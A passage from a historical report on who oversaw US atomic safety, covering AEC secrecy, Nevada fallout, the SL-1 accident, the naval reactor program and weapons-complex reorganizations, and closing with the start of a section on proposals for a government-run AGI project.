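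That same month the Commission's general manager, Carroll Wilson, required that patients in future experiments have some prospect of benefiting, and that two doctors certify in writing that the patient understood and agreed. In November he called for "informed consent in writing." These rules were advanced for the time, but few of the Commission's researchers seem to have received them. The rules also gave officials a new reason for secrecy. None of the seventeen plutonium injections given before Wilson's letters met his terms, so releasing the reports would have shown that the Commission's predecessor had broken the standard the Commission now endorsed. A later report on the injections became the basis for widely used rules on plutonium safety, but the public could not see it until 1971.

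Some of this secrecy came from the military. Haywood was an Army officer, and Wilson wrote in August 1947 that the Commission was still following information policies begun by the War Department. But Wilson and the commissioners could have changed those policies, and in Friedell's case the Army's doctor had been more willing to publish than the civilian agency was. Officials responsible for public relations and insurance claims kept reviewing medical papers before release until at least April 1949.

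The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found that the Commission told the public it limited scientific secrecy to matters of national security, while the government concealed releases of radiation into the environment, such as those at Hanford, partly for other reasons. But classifying human research became much rarer after about 1950, and by 1955 less than 5 percent of the Commission's medical program was classified. The Defense Department's record was no better. The rules on human experiments that Secretary of Defense Charles Wilson issued in 1953 were secret.

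### Fallout from Nevada

The Commission began testing weapons in Nevada in January 1951. The wind carried radioactive dust, or fallout, over nearby towns and, in smaller amounts, over most of the country. The Commission was responsible for both developing the weapons and telling the public whether the tests were safe.

Fallout became a national issue after a 1954 American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. Libby, who became the Commission's main spokesman on the subject, told the Joint Committee in 1957 that the hazards were "relatively small" and that the Soviet threat made testing necessary. He said the Commission's policy was to find and publish the truth about fallout.

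Mazuzan and Walker give a mixed verdict on that claim. The Commission paid for important research and published much of the data. It took its radiation limits from an independent body of scientists, and followed when that body cut the limit for workers by two-thirds, to an average of 5 rems a year. Most scientists agreed that fallout at the time was not a serious short-term danger. But the Commission consistently chose the most reassuring interpretation of the evidence and spoke with more certainty than anyone could justify. It also had no good answer to critics who pointed out that even a small risk, spread over a whole population, could harm many people who had never agreed to it.

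Representative Chet Holifield, who ran the hearings, accused the Commission of following a party line of "play it down." He thought the reason was that an agency whose main job was to develop weapons would find it hard to conclude that testing them was dangerous. Some scientists wanted the Geological Survey, another government agency, to judge the hazards instead. A Nevada farmer told a reporter that he would not believe the Commission "on a stack of Bibles."

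The Commission collected human tissue, including the bones of stillborn infants, to measure fallout in the body, and used a cover story to get the tissue. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found clear records showing that officials kept related information secret for the sake of public relations, but had more trouble finding a national security reason for the secrecy.

Later evidence suggests that the tests did more harm than the Commission's assurances had implied. Radioactive iodine from the tests fell on pastures, passed into cows' milk and collected in the thyroid glands of people who drank it, especially children. In 1997 the National Cancer Institute estimated that this exposure would cause about 49,000 thyroid cancers in the United States over the lifetimes of those exposed, with a range from 11,300 to 212,000. The range is wide because researchers had to reconstruct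 the doses decades later. Doctors can usually treat thyroid cancer successfully, so far fewer people would die of it. If the government had warned people, they could have avoided much of the exposure by switching to powdered or stored milk for a few weeks.

### The Joint Committee as overseer and promoter

The Joint Committee forced the Commission to release the Fermi letter, wrote the reforms of 1957, gave critics of fallout a public hearing and distributed about 20,000 copies of the transcripts. In the 1950s no other body outside the executive branch had the expertise, access and legal powers to do this.

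But its members did not want a cautious nuclear program. At the first annual hearings on the industry, in early 1955, several of them urged the Commission to keep licensing simple and quick. In the summer of the Fermi dispute, Holifield and other Democrats promoted a bill that would have made the government build six prototype power reactors. These Democrats objected more to leaving the work to private utilities than to building reactors quickly. The House narrowly defeated the bill nine days before the Commission issued the permit. Anderson also had a long personal feud with Strauss. Anderson and Holifield therefore had political reasons as well as safety concerns when they discussed with a union official that August how to challenge the permit.

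This helps explain when the Joint Committee was a tough overseer. It doesn't make the safety concerns insincere, since Holifield and Anderson kept returning to them. In 1956 Democrats controlled the committee and disagreed with the Republican administration about who should build reactors. By the mid-1960s utilities were ordering large plants, and the Joint Committee and the Commission both wanted the industry to succeed. James Ramey, who had directed the Joint Committee's staff during the Fermi dispute, became a commissioner in 1962. From then on, the most serious challenges to the Commission came from outside the Joint Committee.

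### The criticism of the 1960s and the end of the Commission

In 1961 the Commission had taken a step toward separating its work of promoting nuclear power from its work of regulating it, by having its director of regulation report to the commissioners instead of the general manager. But the same five commissioners were still responsible for both, and the reactors they licensed were growing quickly.

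In 1966 the safeguards committee began to worry that the melted core of a large reactor might break through the containment building, which could then no longer substitute for distance from populated areas in the worst accidents. The Commission and the industry relied instead on emergency systems that would flood the core with water before it melted. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, much of the emergency water failed to reach the model core. The Commission held hearings on its cooling rules in 1972 and 1973, and experts from its own laboratories testified that they doubted the calculations behind the rules. The Commission tightened the rules, but many people learned from the hearings that its staff had been less sure than its public statements implied.

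Other critics attacked the Commission's view of its responsibilities. In the late 1960s it maintained that it had no authority over the hot water that nuclear plants discharged into rivers and lakes. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at the Commission's Livermore weapons laboratory, argued that its radiation limits could allow thousands of extra cancer deaths a year if the whole population received the permitted dose. The Commission replied that actual doses were far lower. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, that the Commission's rules made "a mockery" of the new National Environmental Policy Act.

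Congress had heard the argument for a separate regulator since 1956. A Joint Committee study concluded in 1957 that the case against separation was stronger for the moment but would weaken once commercial plants were producing power, and by 1974 dozens were. The oil embargo of 1973 gave the government another reason to separate regulation from development, because President Richard Nixon wanted a single agency to develop all forms of energy, and such an agency could hardly regulate nuclear power as well.

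President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974, and the Atomic Energy Commission closed the following January. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the safeguards committee and the licensing of civilian reactors. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over reactor development and the weapons program. Congress had ended the conflict of interest for commercial power but not at the weapons plants, where one civilian agency still both ran the work and judged its safety.

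## Reactors run by the Army and the Navy

Three cases provide the closest evidence of how the armed forces would have handled atomic safety: the Manhattan District's safety record, a small reactor that servicemen operated in Idaho, and the Navy's ship reactors. The two reactor cases are useful to compare because military crews ran the reactors and the Commission played a large part in both.

### The Army's safety record, 1942 to 1946

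Colonel Stafford Warren, a radiologist from the University of Rochester, headed the Manhattan District's Medical Section. His staff set radiation rules and checked sites, while the contractors' doctors looked after their own workers. The District had a good record in ordinary industrial safety, with 62 deaths and 3,879 disabling injuries from January 1943 to June 1945, a rate about 62 percent below that of private industry. But such figures mostly reflect falls, burns and crushed limbs, whereas a cancer from radiation can take decades to appear.

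The Trinity test of July 16, 1945, in New Mexico, was the first time the Army put the public at risk from fallout. Los Alamos scientists warned only weeks beforehand that the wind might carry dangerous dust over nearby ranches and towns. Groves worried that safety preparations would give away the secret but agreed to them. Monitors followed the cloud by car, and 160 soldiers waited with enough vehicles to move 450 people. The Army went ahead in a week of thunderstorms, against its meteorologist's advice, because Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam.

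Nobody ordered an evacuation, although monitors found high readings in a canyon northeast of the site and later discovered a family living there. The Army told the public that an ammunition dump had exploded. Five days after the test, Warren, the Army's doctor, told Groves that the dust had been a potentially very serious hazard over a band about 90 miles long. He recommended that any future site have no people within 150 miles. The civilian Commission that replaced the Army was less cautious than Warren on this point. It later chose a test site in Nevada about 65 miles from Las Vegas.

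The District's two fatal radiation accidents happened at Los Alamos, in experiments to measure how close a plutonium core was to criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself. On August 21, 1945, Harry Daghlian was stacking metal bricks around a core to reflect neutrons back into it when he dropped one on top. He died 25 days later. The laboratory set up a review committee and required at least two people at such experiments. On May 21, 1946, Louis Slotin was using a screwdriver to hold a metal shell slightly above the same core while seven people watched. The screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later. The laboratory banned doing the work by hand only after this second accident, and moved it to remote control.

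Both men were civilians in a laboratory that the University of California ran for the Army, and they understood the danger as well as anyone. Even after the first death, the laboratory had no one who would forbid an expert to use a method that depended on a steady hand.

### SL-1

The Army never owned SL-1, though people usually call it an Army reactor. The Defense Department asked in 1955 for a small power plant for remote bases, and the Commission had its Argonne laboratory design and build a prototype at the Idaho test station. The reactor produced three megawatts of heat. According to Idaho National Laboratory (2024), the Commission thought the reactor didn't need a containment building there.

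A reactor's control rods absorb neutrons, and pulling them out lets the chain reaction grow. SL-1 had five rods, and raising the central one alone could make the reactor critical. The Atomic Energy Commission's *SL-1 Accident* (1961), the findings of a board that the agency's general manager appointed, puts the necessary lift at about 16 inches. Raising the rod another six to eight inches at about two feet a second would have caused a power surge as large as the one in the accident.

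The reactor was also deteriorating. Argonne had welded strips containing boron, another neutron absorber, to the fuel so that the boron would burn away as the fuel did. The strips bowed and crumbled, and by late 1960 the operators estimated that about 18 percent of the boron was missing. The loss left the control rods less able to keep the reactor shut down. Taking out fuel for inspection knocked off more boron, so an internal review recommended ending the inspections and continuing to run the reactor. In November the operators added strips of cadmium to make up for some of the lost boron.

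The rods had been sticking as well. On December 23, 1960, the crew released all five to shut the reactor down for maintenance. Two fell cleanly, one dropped half an inch and stuck, and two did not fall, so the crew drove those three in. Supervisors had ordered each shift on December 20 and 21 to move the rods up and down to keep them free, but suspended this on December 22 during a special power run. One of the supervisors thought the pause probably explained why the rods stuck the next day. The contractor's project manager testified that he did not know of any significant trouble with the rods.

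On the evening of January 3, 1961, three servicemen began reconnecting the rods to their drive machinery, which meant lifting them by hand. The training procedure limited the lift to four inches but gave no reason. At about nine o'clock the reactor exploded. Two of the men died at once and the third within about two hours. The investigators thought the most likely cause was a large, fast movement of the central rod, which might have stuck and then come free while someone was pulling hard. They had no direct evidence for this. The central rod had given less trouble than the others and had fallen cleanly on December 23.

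The investigators could say much more about who had been in charge.

| Body | Its part in SL-1 | Where its supervision stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Argonne laboratory | Designed, built and first ran the reactor | No official role after February 1959 |
| Combustion Engineering, a private company | Ran the reactor under contract | Project manager on site about half the time, with no company supervisor on routine night shifts |
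| Military crew | Operated the reactor around the clock | Little training in reactor physics |
| Commission's Idaho office | Managed the contract | Safety visits did not cover the nuclear safety of operations |
| Army Reactors office, inside the Commission | Planned the program | Its officials believed they could not give orders about operations |
| Commission's licensing staff and safeguards committee | Reviewed the design in 1958 | No duty to look again |

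The gaps in this arrangement made one another worse. The 1958 reviewers had approved operation at up to three megawatts and wanted a new hazards study before any increase. The Idaho office later allowed 4.7 megawatts without one because it considered the change insignificant. Headquarters knew about the missing boron but apparently not about the rods. Combustion Engineering suggested having its own supervisors there regularly. The Idaho office and the Army Reactors office thought that adding them to routine night shifts would defeat one purpose of the project, to learn whether a military crew could run such a plant alone.

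The board cleared the military crew, as a group, of responsibility and held the contractor immediately responsible. It also held officials up through the Commission partly responsible, writing that responsibility "cannot be limited to any one person or group." It thought the contractor and the crew together might have been less effective than a single organization. Because the Commission was investigating itself, these criticisms are more credible than a finding that cleared its own staff would have been.

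Idaho National Laboratory's *The Aftermath* (2024) describes what changed. A commissioner told Congress that no future design would let one rod make a reactor critical. At the Idaho station, two-page procedures grew into thick books, and some reactors stayed shut for two years while committees reviewed them. The Army went on testing a truck-mounted reactor, which ran for only 664 hours before corrosion and leaks ended its operation. The Army ended its Idaho program in 1965 because reactors cost too much to build, although they looked cheaper over their lifetimes. The armed forces have since returned to small reactors. *Navy installing advanced nuclear microreactor at Indiana command* (Ceder, 2026) describes one that will power a naval base independently of the civilian grid.

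### The naval reactor program

Captain Hyman Rickover, an engineer in the Navy's Bureau of Ships, went to Oak Ridge in 1946 to learn about reactors. He concluded that the Navy could not build a nuclear submarine without the Commission, which held the legal monopoly. In August 1948 the Navy made him head of a new nuclear power branch, and by 1949 he had arranged to run the Commission's side of the work too. He could then request something as a naval officer and approve it as a Commission official. His first submarine, *Nautilus*, went to sea under nuclear power in 1955, after his staff tested a full-size prototype of its reactor at the Idaho station where SL-1 later stood.

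The two programs shared an owner, a test site and the use of military operators, but differed in who made the technical decisions. According to the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025), Rickover's headquarters engineers made every major decision about design, purchasing, operation, maintenance and training, and their successors still do. Companies build the parts and run the laboratories, but headquarters sets the specifications and keeps its own representatives on site. Rickover's test of responsibility was whether "you can point your finger at the person" when something goes wrong, and the SL-1 board could not identify such a person.

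The same office controls the operators. Enlisted sailors and officers spend 24 weeks in a classroom and 24 weeks training on a working reactor. They must qualify on a working reactor before joining a ship, and again on board. Officers also take an examination set by headquarters. Houston (2026), in *Statement of Admiral William Houston*, told a Senate subcommittee that he personally interviews hundreds of officer candidates, as Rickover did. Rickover also insisted that operators understand the reason for a procedure as well as its steps. The SL-1 crew, by contrast, had a four-inch limit but no explanation of what would happen if they exceeded it.

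Rickover ran the program for more than 33 years. On February 1, 1982, the day after he retired, President Ronald Reagan signed Executive Order 12344 to preserve the arrangement, and Congress later made it permanent law. A single director, who may be an admiral or a civilian, serves for eight years and is responsible for naval reactors from research to disposal. The director also holds a senior post in the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that runs nuclear weapons work. The program is therefore part military and part civilian, and unusually, one person holds the authority of both the Navy and the Energy Department.

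As of December 2024, the Navy's nuclear propulsion program was operating 97 reactors and had accumulated more than 7,600 reactor-years of operation. *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Bradford, 2026) reports that no incident has exposed anyone to 10 rem, the level at which the Energy Department requires an accident investigation board. The program adopted 5 rem as a firm yearly limit in 1967, seven years before the Atomic Energy Commission did, and nobody in the program has received more than 2 rem in a year since 1979. Total exposure in 2025 was about 2 percent of its 1966 peak, although more ships were in service.

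If the record is right, the average rate is, with 95 percent confidence, no higher than about one such accident in 2,500 reactor-years. At that rate, 97 reactors would have one roughly every 26 years. The record is therefore strong, but it does not guarantee that the next decade will be free of accidents.

*Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026) records the loss of the submarines *Thresher* in 1963 and *Scorpion* in 1968, but does not list either as a reactor accident. The cause of *Scorpion*'s loss remains disputed. The Navy's inquiry into *Thresher*, which sank with 129 people aboard, concluded that a pipe had probably burst and that the reactor had then shut down, leaving the submarine without the power to drive itself to the surface. The shutdown protected the reactor when the crew needed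 propulsion, and the program afterward changed its procedures so that crews could restart reactors sooner.

Nearly all of these figures come from the program itself, though outsiders have checked some of them. In 1983 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health found the exposure records at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard complete and thought unreported accidents there extremely unlikely. In 1991 Congress's auditors found, after a 14-month review, that the program's laboratories measured and reported exposures accurately.

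The record of injury claims is less reassuring about self-reporting, because the program chooses which official findings against it to include in its totals. Since 2023 it has left new veterans' claims out of its main table because it considers the awards scientifically unjustified. The table shows 73 awards over the program's whole history, while the Department of Veterans Affairs granted 128 in 2025 alone. The program discloses the exclusion in a note, and it may be right about the science, since 89 percent of those claims involved lifetime doses under 1 rem.

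Its laboratories have also left contamination behind. ExchangeMonitor's *Naval reactor office could save billions partnering with EM, but risk involved* (2026) cites an estimate of $6.5 billion to clean up four sites.

### Uniforms, responsibility and money

All the Army's small reactors together, SL-1 included, ran for fewer than 100 reactor-years. If they had carried the same risk per year as naval reactors, the chance that the one fatal accident would happen in one of them was little more than 1 percent. But most naval reactor-years came long after 1961, when the whole industry had learned from SL-1. A comparison that stopped in 1961 would be between two young programs, one of which had a fatal accident. Ten years after the naval program began, it had only four nuclear submarines in operation, according to Seapower's *Naval Reactors Celebrates 75 Years*.

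The Army and Navy reactors also differed in design. SL-1 was a boiling-water prototype that its designers had tried to keep small and simple. The Navy settled on pressurized-water reactors after trying a liquid-metal design in one submarine, and then had decades to refine a single type. It also had far more money. The Department of Energy (2025) requested $2.346 billion for the Navy's reactor program for fiscal 2026, which excludes what the Navy spends from its own budget. The program's two main laboratories employ nearly 8,000 people, while Combustion Engineering had about six technical staff at SL-1. Those staff would have benefited from more engineers as well as a clear chain of command.

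Even so, the comparison shows that military operation alone does not make a reactor dangerous or safe, since servicemen ran both the Army's and the Navy's reactors. Soviet sailors also ran pressurized-water reactors, and in July 1961 a coolant leak aboard the submarine *K-19* gave eight of its crew radiation doses that killed them within weeks. Civilian ownership did not prevent the SL-1 accident either.

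Clear responsibility and technical authority fit the cases better. At SL-1, both the contractor and the Commission's operating staff included people who knew about the rods and the boron, and the contractor had immediate responsibility for operations. But some of that knowledge did not reach senior staff, and the Commission had not clearly assigned the job of checking the reactor's safety once it was running. In the naval program, one office sets the standards, has its own representatives on site and can act on what they find. The SL-1 investigators reached a similar explanation from their own evidence, without comparing the two programs, which supports it more than the contrast alone could. It is still a hypothesis based on a few cases, and Slotin's death casts doubt on the part that relies on expertise, because he had ample technical authority.

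The naval program also conflicts with one lesson of the Commission's history, that an agency should not judge the safety of its own work. According to Department of Energy budget documents, the naval office is responsible for both setting and enforcing its safety standards. The department keeps a representative at each shipyard, but that person reports to the program's own director. Nobody there has the independence of the Commission official who held out against the Navy over a missile's safety.

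This has probably worked partly because the Navy would suffer quickly from its own mistakes. Its crews live beside the reactors for months, and a serious accident could end the permission its ships need to enter more than 150 ports in over 50 countries. The Commission's managers at Hanford did not face the same pressure, because the people living downwind did not know what the plant was releasing.

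## Attempts to move weapons work back to the Defense Department, 1975 to 2014

The Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which inherited the Commission's weapons program, existed mainly to find new sources of energy, and some members of Congress doubted that weapons work belonged there. Section 307(b) of the 1974 reorganization law therefore required a review of whether to move the work to the Defense Department or another agency. Congress and the White House reconsidered the question several times over the next forty years and left the work with a civilian agency each time, though their reasons varied.

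### The 1976 study

ERDA's staff wrote the first study with the Defense Department's help and finished it in January 1976. ERDA (1976) compared seven alternatives. Two left management and funding with ERDA, and two kept ERDA in charge but had the Defense Department pay part of the cost. The other three also moved management of some of the work to the Defense Department.

The main argument for the move was cost. ERDA paid for warheads out of its own budget, so the Defense Department's budget for a new missile did not include the warhead. Commanders therefore had little reason to ask for a cheaper one. Some people also thought it tidier to put all defense work under one department.

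The main argument against a transfer was that the weapons program shared its plants with civilian programs. The government had stopped enriching uranium for weapons in 1964, and its three enrichment plants now worked almost entirely for commercial power stations. The Savannah River Plant in South Carolina still made weapons material, but it also made plutonium-238 for spacecraft and heart pacemakers, and ERDA expected the plant's laboratory to lead work on civilian nuclear waste. The weapons laboratories did energy research too. ERDA's staff thought that dividing these sites would waste equipment and damage the civilian work.

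ERDA had an obvious interest in keeping the weapons program, but the Secretary of Defense also recommended leaving it there. In his *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Defense-Related Programs* (1976), President Ford accepted their joint advice. He also agreed that the Defense Department should show Congress what ERDA was spending on each new weapon, which partly answered the argument about cost without moving the program. In 1977 Congress merged ERDA into the new Department of Energy, and only one member asked whether weapons belonged in a civilian energy agency.

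### The Blue Ribbon Task Group of 1985

In the mid-1980s Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner led an effort to put the weapons laboratories under the Defense Department. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1999), the Reagan administration held them off by agreeing to a study. On January 18, 1985, the White House set up a seven-member task group, and the President chose three of the members, including the chairman (White House, 1985). Reagan picked William Clark, his former national security adviser, to lead it.

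The task group reported in July that the division of work between the two departments was basically sound but poorly coordinated. The Military Liaison Committee, which spoke for the armed forces, could not make the departments weigh the military's wishes against the cost of meeting them. In 1986 Congress replaced the committee with the Nuclear Weapons Council, on which both departments sat, giving the Defense Department more say over the program but not ownership of it.

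The task group also wanted each department to keep making its own judgments about safety. It suggested a presidential directive defining how both would judge whether weapons were safe and secure, and the Energy Department agreed, according to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Surety Report* (1985). A single department could still have had two safety offices, but both would have answered to the same Secretary.

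### The Rudman report and the National Nuclear Security Administration

The next attempt followed a spy scandal. In 1995 an American intelligence agency obtained a Chinese document describing seven American warheads, including the one on the Trident II missile. By early 1999 critics were attacking the Energy Department for lax security. On March 18 President Clinton asked his Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, led by former Senator Warren Rudman, to examine security at the weapons laboratories. Rudman's panel of four included Sidney Drell.

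The panel took three months and interviewed more than 100 witnesses. It praised the laboratories' science but called their security record the worst its members had ever seen. After months of scandal, an employee could still copy weapon secrets onto a tape and walk out with it. The panel blamed the staff's attitudes and a management structure in which nobody was clearly responsible. Sandia's contractor dealt with a local federal office of about 55 people, a regional office of about 1,300, and several headquarters offices. The panel concluded that the department was "incapable of reforming itself."

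The panel proposed either a semi-autonomous agency inside the Energy Department or a wholly independent one like NASA. Its members disagreed about which was better, but all thought the laboratories should never go to the Defense Department. They argued briefly that the Defense Department already had several semi-autonomous agencies to manage, and that the original decision to use a civilian agency "still makes sense."

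Some of the panel's own evidence pointed the other way. Its model for good security was the National Reconnaissance Office, the Defense Department agency that runs spy satellites. A senior CIA official had told the panel that the office had the best security in the government. The panel also noted that the Defense Department and its contractors had long held the same warhead information, so the leak might not have come from the laboratories. Its better argument for civilian management, which did not mention the Defense Department, was probably that the laboratories needed to recruit first-rate scientists, who would want contact with colleagues outside weapons work and abroad.

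Congress chose the semi-autonomous agency, creating the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) in a law that Clinton signed on October 5, 1999. The NNSA took over the weapons laboratories and plants, work against the spread of nuclear weapons, and the naval reactor program. A former Energy Department official told UPI (2009) that the arrangement was a compromise between Energy Secretary Bill Richardson and Republicans who wanted to take the weapons complex out of the department altogether. The separation was weak from the start. When Clinton signed the law, he told Richardson to carry out the new administrator's duties for the time being. He also let Energy Department officials hold NNSA posts while keeping their old ones.

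### The transfer idea of 2009

The Obama administration reopened the question within weeks of taking office. In *Organizational Assessment of the NNSA* (2009), the budget office instructed the Defense and Energy Departments to assess the costs and benefits of moving the agency or parts of it to the Defense Department, starting in fiscal year 2011. The two departments were to lead the study together and finish by September 30.

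Opponents of a transfer included critics of the NNSA. Senator Jeff Bingaman of New Mexico, whose state has two of the three weapons laboratories, called the agency a failure but thought a transfer would make it harder for the laboratories to do nonmilitary research, according to *Labs Study Assailed* (2009). Representative Ellen Tauscher of California told the budget office that the existing arrangement ensured "some independence from the military" and that other countries would see a transfer as militarization. She also thought it an odd time to rely on the Pentagon, given the military's recent neglect of its nuclear duties, Inside Defense reported. The Air Force had mistakenly shipped missile parts to Taiwan in 2006 and moved nuclear weapons without authorization in 2007. Investigators found a serious loss of expertise and discipline in its nuclear work, according to the Task Force on Nuclear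 Weapons Management's *The Air Force's Nuclear Mission*.

The geophysicist Raymond Jeanloz made the fullest safety case against the move in *Putting US Nuclear Complex Under Pentagon Oversight Is a Bad Idea*. Every year the Secretaries of Energy and Defense both report to the President on whether the weapons are safe and reliable. The laboratories supply most of the technical evidence, and the Defense Department, as the customer, examines it. Jeanloz argued that this check would be hard to keep inside one department, and expected the long-term safety of unused weapons to lose out to the needs of troops in combat. A single Secretary could settle a dispute between designers and commanders before the President heard about it, although the delays over Sandia's safety devices had shown that two Secretaries could also leave a known problem alone for years.

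Lobsenz's *Key Senators Protest NNSA Move* reports that the leaders of three Senate committees, from both parties, asked the budget office to drop the plan. The departments missed a deadline, and the budget office then abandoned the study. No official body had weighed the arguments, so the episode is stronger evidence of what Congress would accept than of which department would have run the program better.

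A task force of the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, rejected the same idea that year because its members feared that nuclear work would get less attention in the Pentagon bureaucracy, according to Kramer's *New agency is proposed to run weapons labs*. Supporters of transfer, by contrast, usually assumed that a military department would give weapons a higher priority.

The Defense Department then used money to gain influence. In 2010 it agreed with the Energy Department to shift $5.7 billion of its budget authority to the NNSA's weapons and naval reactor programs over five years, with joint annual reviews. Young (2012) objected in *DOD Agreement Sheds Light on NNSA Problems* that this blurred the line between civilian and military responsibility.

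### The Augustine-Mies panel of 2014

Congress ordered another review in the defense authorization law for fiscal 2013, saying that the existing system was broken. Norman Augustine, a former head of the arms company Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral who had commanded the country's strategic nuclear forces, led the review's twelve-member panel. They gave their early findings in March 2014, testifying that the weapons still worked but that "the NNSA experiment" had failed (House Armed Services Committee, *Interim Report of the Advisory Panel*, 2015).

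Much of their evidence could have supported a transfer to the Defense Department. The military no longer trusted the NNSA to deliver on time or on budget. The Nuclear Weapons Council had approved a long-term plan for warheads, and within a month the NNSA announced that it could not carry it out. More than half of the agency's facilities were over 40 years old. Augustine had also investigated a 2012 break-in at the Y-12 uranium plant by a nun and two other protesters. The protesters went to prison and the contractor lost its contract. As far as Augustine could learn, the responsible government employees were either transferred to jobs at the same level or faced no action.

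According to ExchangeMonitor, the panel considered both an independent agency and a move to the Defense Department, but recommended returning the work to the Energy Secretary's direct control. Its members thought that the worst problems were cultural and would persist wherever the program was housed. Mies pointed out that the Air Force's missile crews also had morale problems. In later testimony, *Report of the Congressional Advisory Panel*, Augustine (2016) also argued for keeping the weapons laboratories close to the others, noting that Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz had been able to draw on experts from the whole laboratory system during the nuclear negotiations with Iran. Augustine wanted a Cabinet secretary with that kind of knowledge in charge, and called an independent agency a "very inferior second-best option."

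The recommendation had two weaknesses. Representative Mac Thornberry, who had helped create the NNSA, objected that it would restore the arrangement that had failed before 1999. Several panel members also had ties to the companies that ran the laboratories, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Advisory panel tells Congress nuclear weapons complex too big and too old* (2014). Mies was a director of one of these companies and sat on the boards of two laboratories. These ties matter more for the panel's complaint that the government supervised its contractors in too much detail than for the choice between departments.

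Congress kept the NNSA. A later proposal to give it more independence was dropped from a defense bill after the White House and Energy Secretary Rick Perry opposed it, NBC Philadelphia reported. Another review, the National Academies' *Governance and Management of the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2020), found improvement since 2014. This partly supports the panel's view that the agency's place in the government was not its main problem.

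### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

These reviews mostly concerned money, security and management, and paid little attention to who checked the safety of the weapons plants. ERDA and then the Energy Department checked it themselves, as the Commission had. In 1977 Congress's audit office, the GAO, recommended changing the law to provide independent assessments of ERDA's nuclear facilities. The GAO was mainly concerned about the theft of nuclear material, and one of its three options would have left the assessments with ERDA.

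The Chernobyl accident of April 1986 drew attention to the department's aging reactors. One of them, at Hanford, used graphite as Chernobyl's did and lacked a modern containment building. The department shut it down in January 1987. Later that year a National Academy of Sciences committee found that the department relied almost entirely on its contractors to identify safety problems, and recommended outside oversight. In August 1988 operators at Savannah River kept trying to restart a reactor even though they could not explain its behavior. The department then closed that reactor too, which left it with no large reactors making weapons material.

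Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board the following month. Its five members come from civilian life and must be respected experts in nuclear safety. The President appoints them for five-year terms with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same party. They may not work for the Energy Department or its contractors, or have significant financial ties to either.

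The law requires the Energy Secretary to give the Board access to the facilities, people and information it needs. The Board can station inspectors at the plants, hold hearings and compel witnesses to testify. It cannot fine anyone, refuse a license or close a plant. If it finds a problem, it sends the Secretary a recommendation and publishes it. The Secretary must accept or reject the recommendation in writing and give reasons for a rejection. The Board can repeat its advice, but the Secretary makes the final decision and has to explain it to Congress. If the Board finds an imminent or severe threat to public health, the decision goes to the President.

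Like the 1957 reform of the reactor safeguards committee, this procedure makes it harder to ignore expert advice quietly. But the Board's authority does not cover naval reactors or the safety of the weapons themselves. According to the House Armed Services Committee, the Drell panel proposed in 1990 that a separate committee advise both Secretaries on weapons.

The department's most direct challenge to the Board was Order 140.1, an internal rule issued in May 2018. The order limited the Board's access to many lower-hazard facilities and let officials withhold documents on decisions they had not yet made. It also excluded workers inside the plants from its definition of public safety. The department said it wanted to clarify roles and speak with one voice. The Board replied that the order conflicted with the law and held public hearings on it. In December 2019 Congress settled the dispute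 by giving the Board "prompt and unfettered access" regardless of a facility's hazard category and stating that the Board's work covered employees and contractors. The department rewrote its order in 2020.

The Board could not order the department to restore its access. Congress had to step in, which took a year and a half. The Board's position inside the government was also insecure, since in 2017 its own chairman, Sean Sullivan, had proposed to the White House budget office that it be abolished. Oversight also cannot prevent every accident. The Board was already responsible for reviewing the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico when a drum of radioactive waste burst there in February 2014.

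### Operators and overseers

A civilian operator and an independent overseer do different jobs. The Energy Department, like the Commission before it, has production goals that a safety problem can disrupt, so its managers may want to believe that a plant is safe enough to run even if they put civilian values first. The Board's members have no production target, so they lose nothing by reporting that a plant is unsafe. But they also don't bear the consequences of a delay, which is one reason to leave the final decision to someone who does.

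Congress did not create the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, the weapons plants' first permanent outside safety body, until 1988, 42 years after the 1946 Act. It did not give the Board the power to stop work, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has over commercial reactors. The Board's design does not depend on a civilian operator, so Congress could have given it the same access to the plants if they had moved to the Defense Department in 1976 or 1985, although military secrecy might have made that access harder to enforce.

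## Proposals for who should run an American AGI project, 2024 to 2026

In 1945 Congress had to decide who would run plants that the government already owned. Private companies own today's most capable AI models, so anyone proposing a national AGI project has to explain how the government would gain control of the work and which part of the government would exercise it. Proposals since 2024 range from a computing center under a general to a testing program in the Energy Department. Few specify who would own the models, who could stop unsafe work, and who could overrule a decision to stop it.

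### National security control

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading AI companies to merge into it more or less voluntarily, Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He thought the researchers would probably not work for the military, and that their employers would deal with the Defense Department much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, perhaps through a joint venture between AI companies, cloud providers and the government. Aschenbrenner noted that this would give private companies an unusually large role in something comparable to a weapon of mass destruction, because companies make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished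 one.

He presented this mainly as a forecast, though he also called the project the only sane option. He doubted that any company could stop China from stealing its model weights, and he did not think a chief executive should command what might become the world's most powerful weapon. He also thought competing companies would struggle to slow down together, and that ordinary regulation could not keep up once AI systems were accelerating AI research. In one of his examples, the project's leaders must decide whether to delay the next training run by three months when the safety measurements are ambiguous and intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead.

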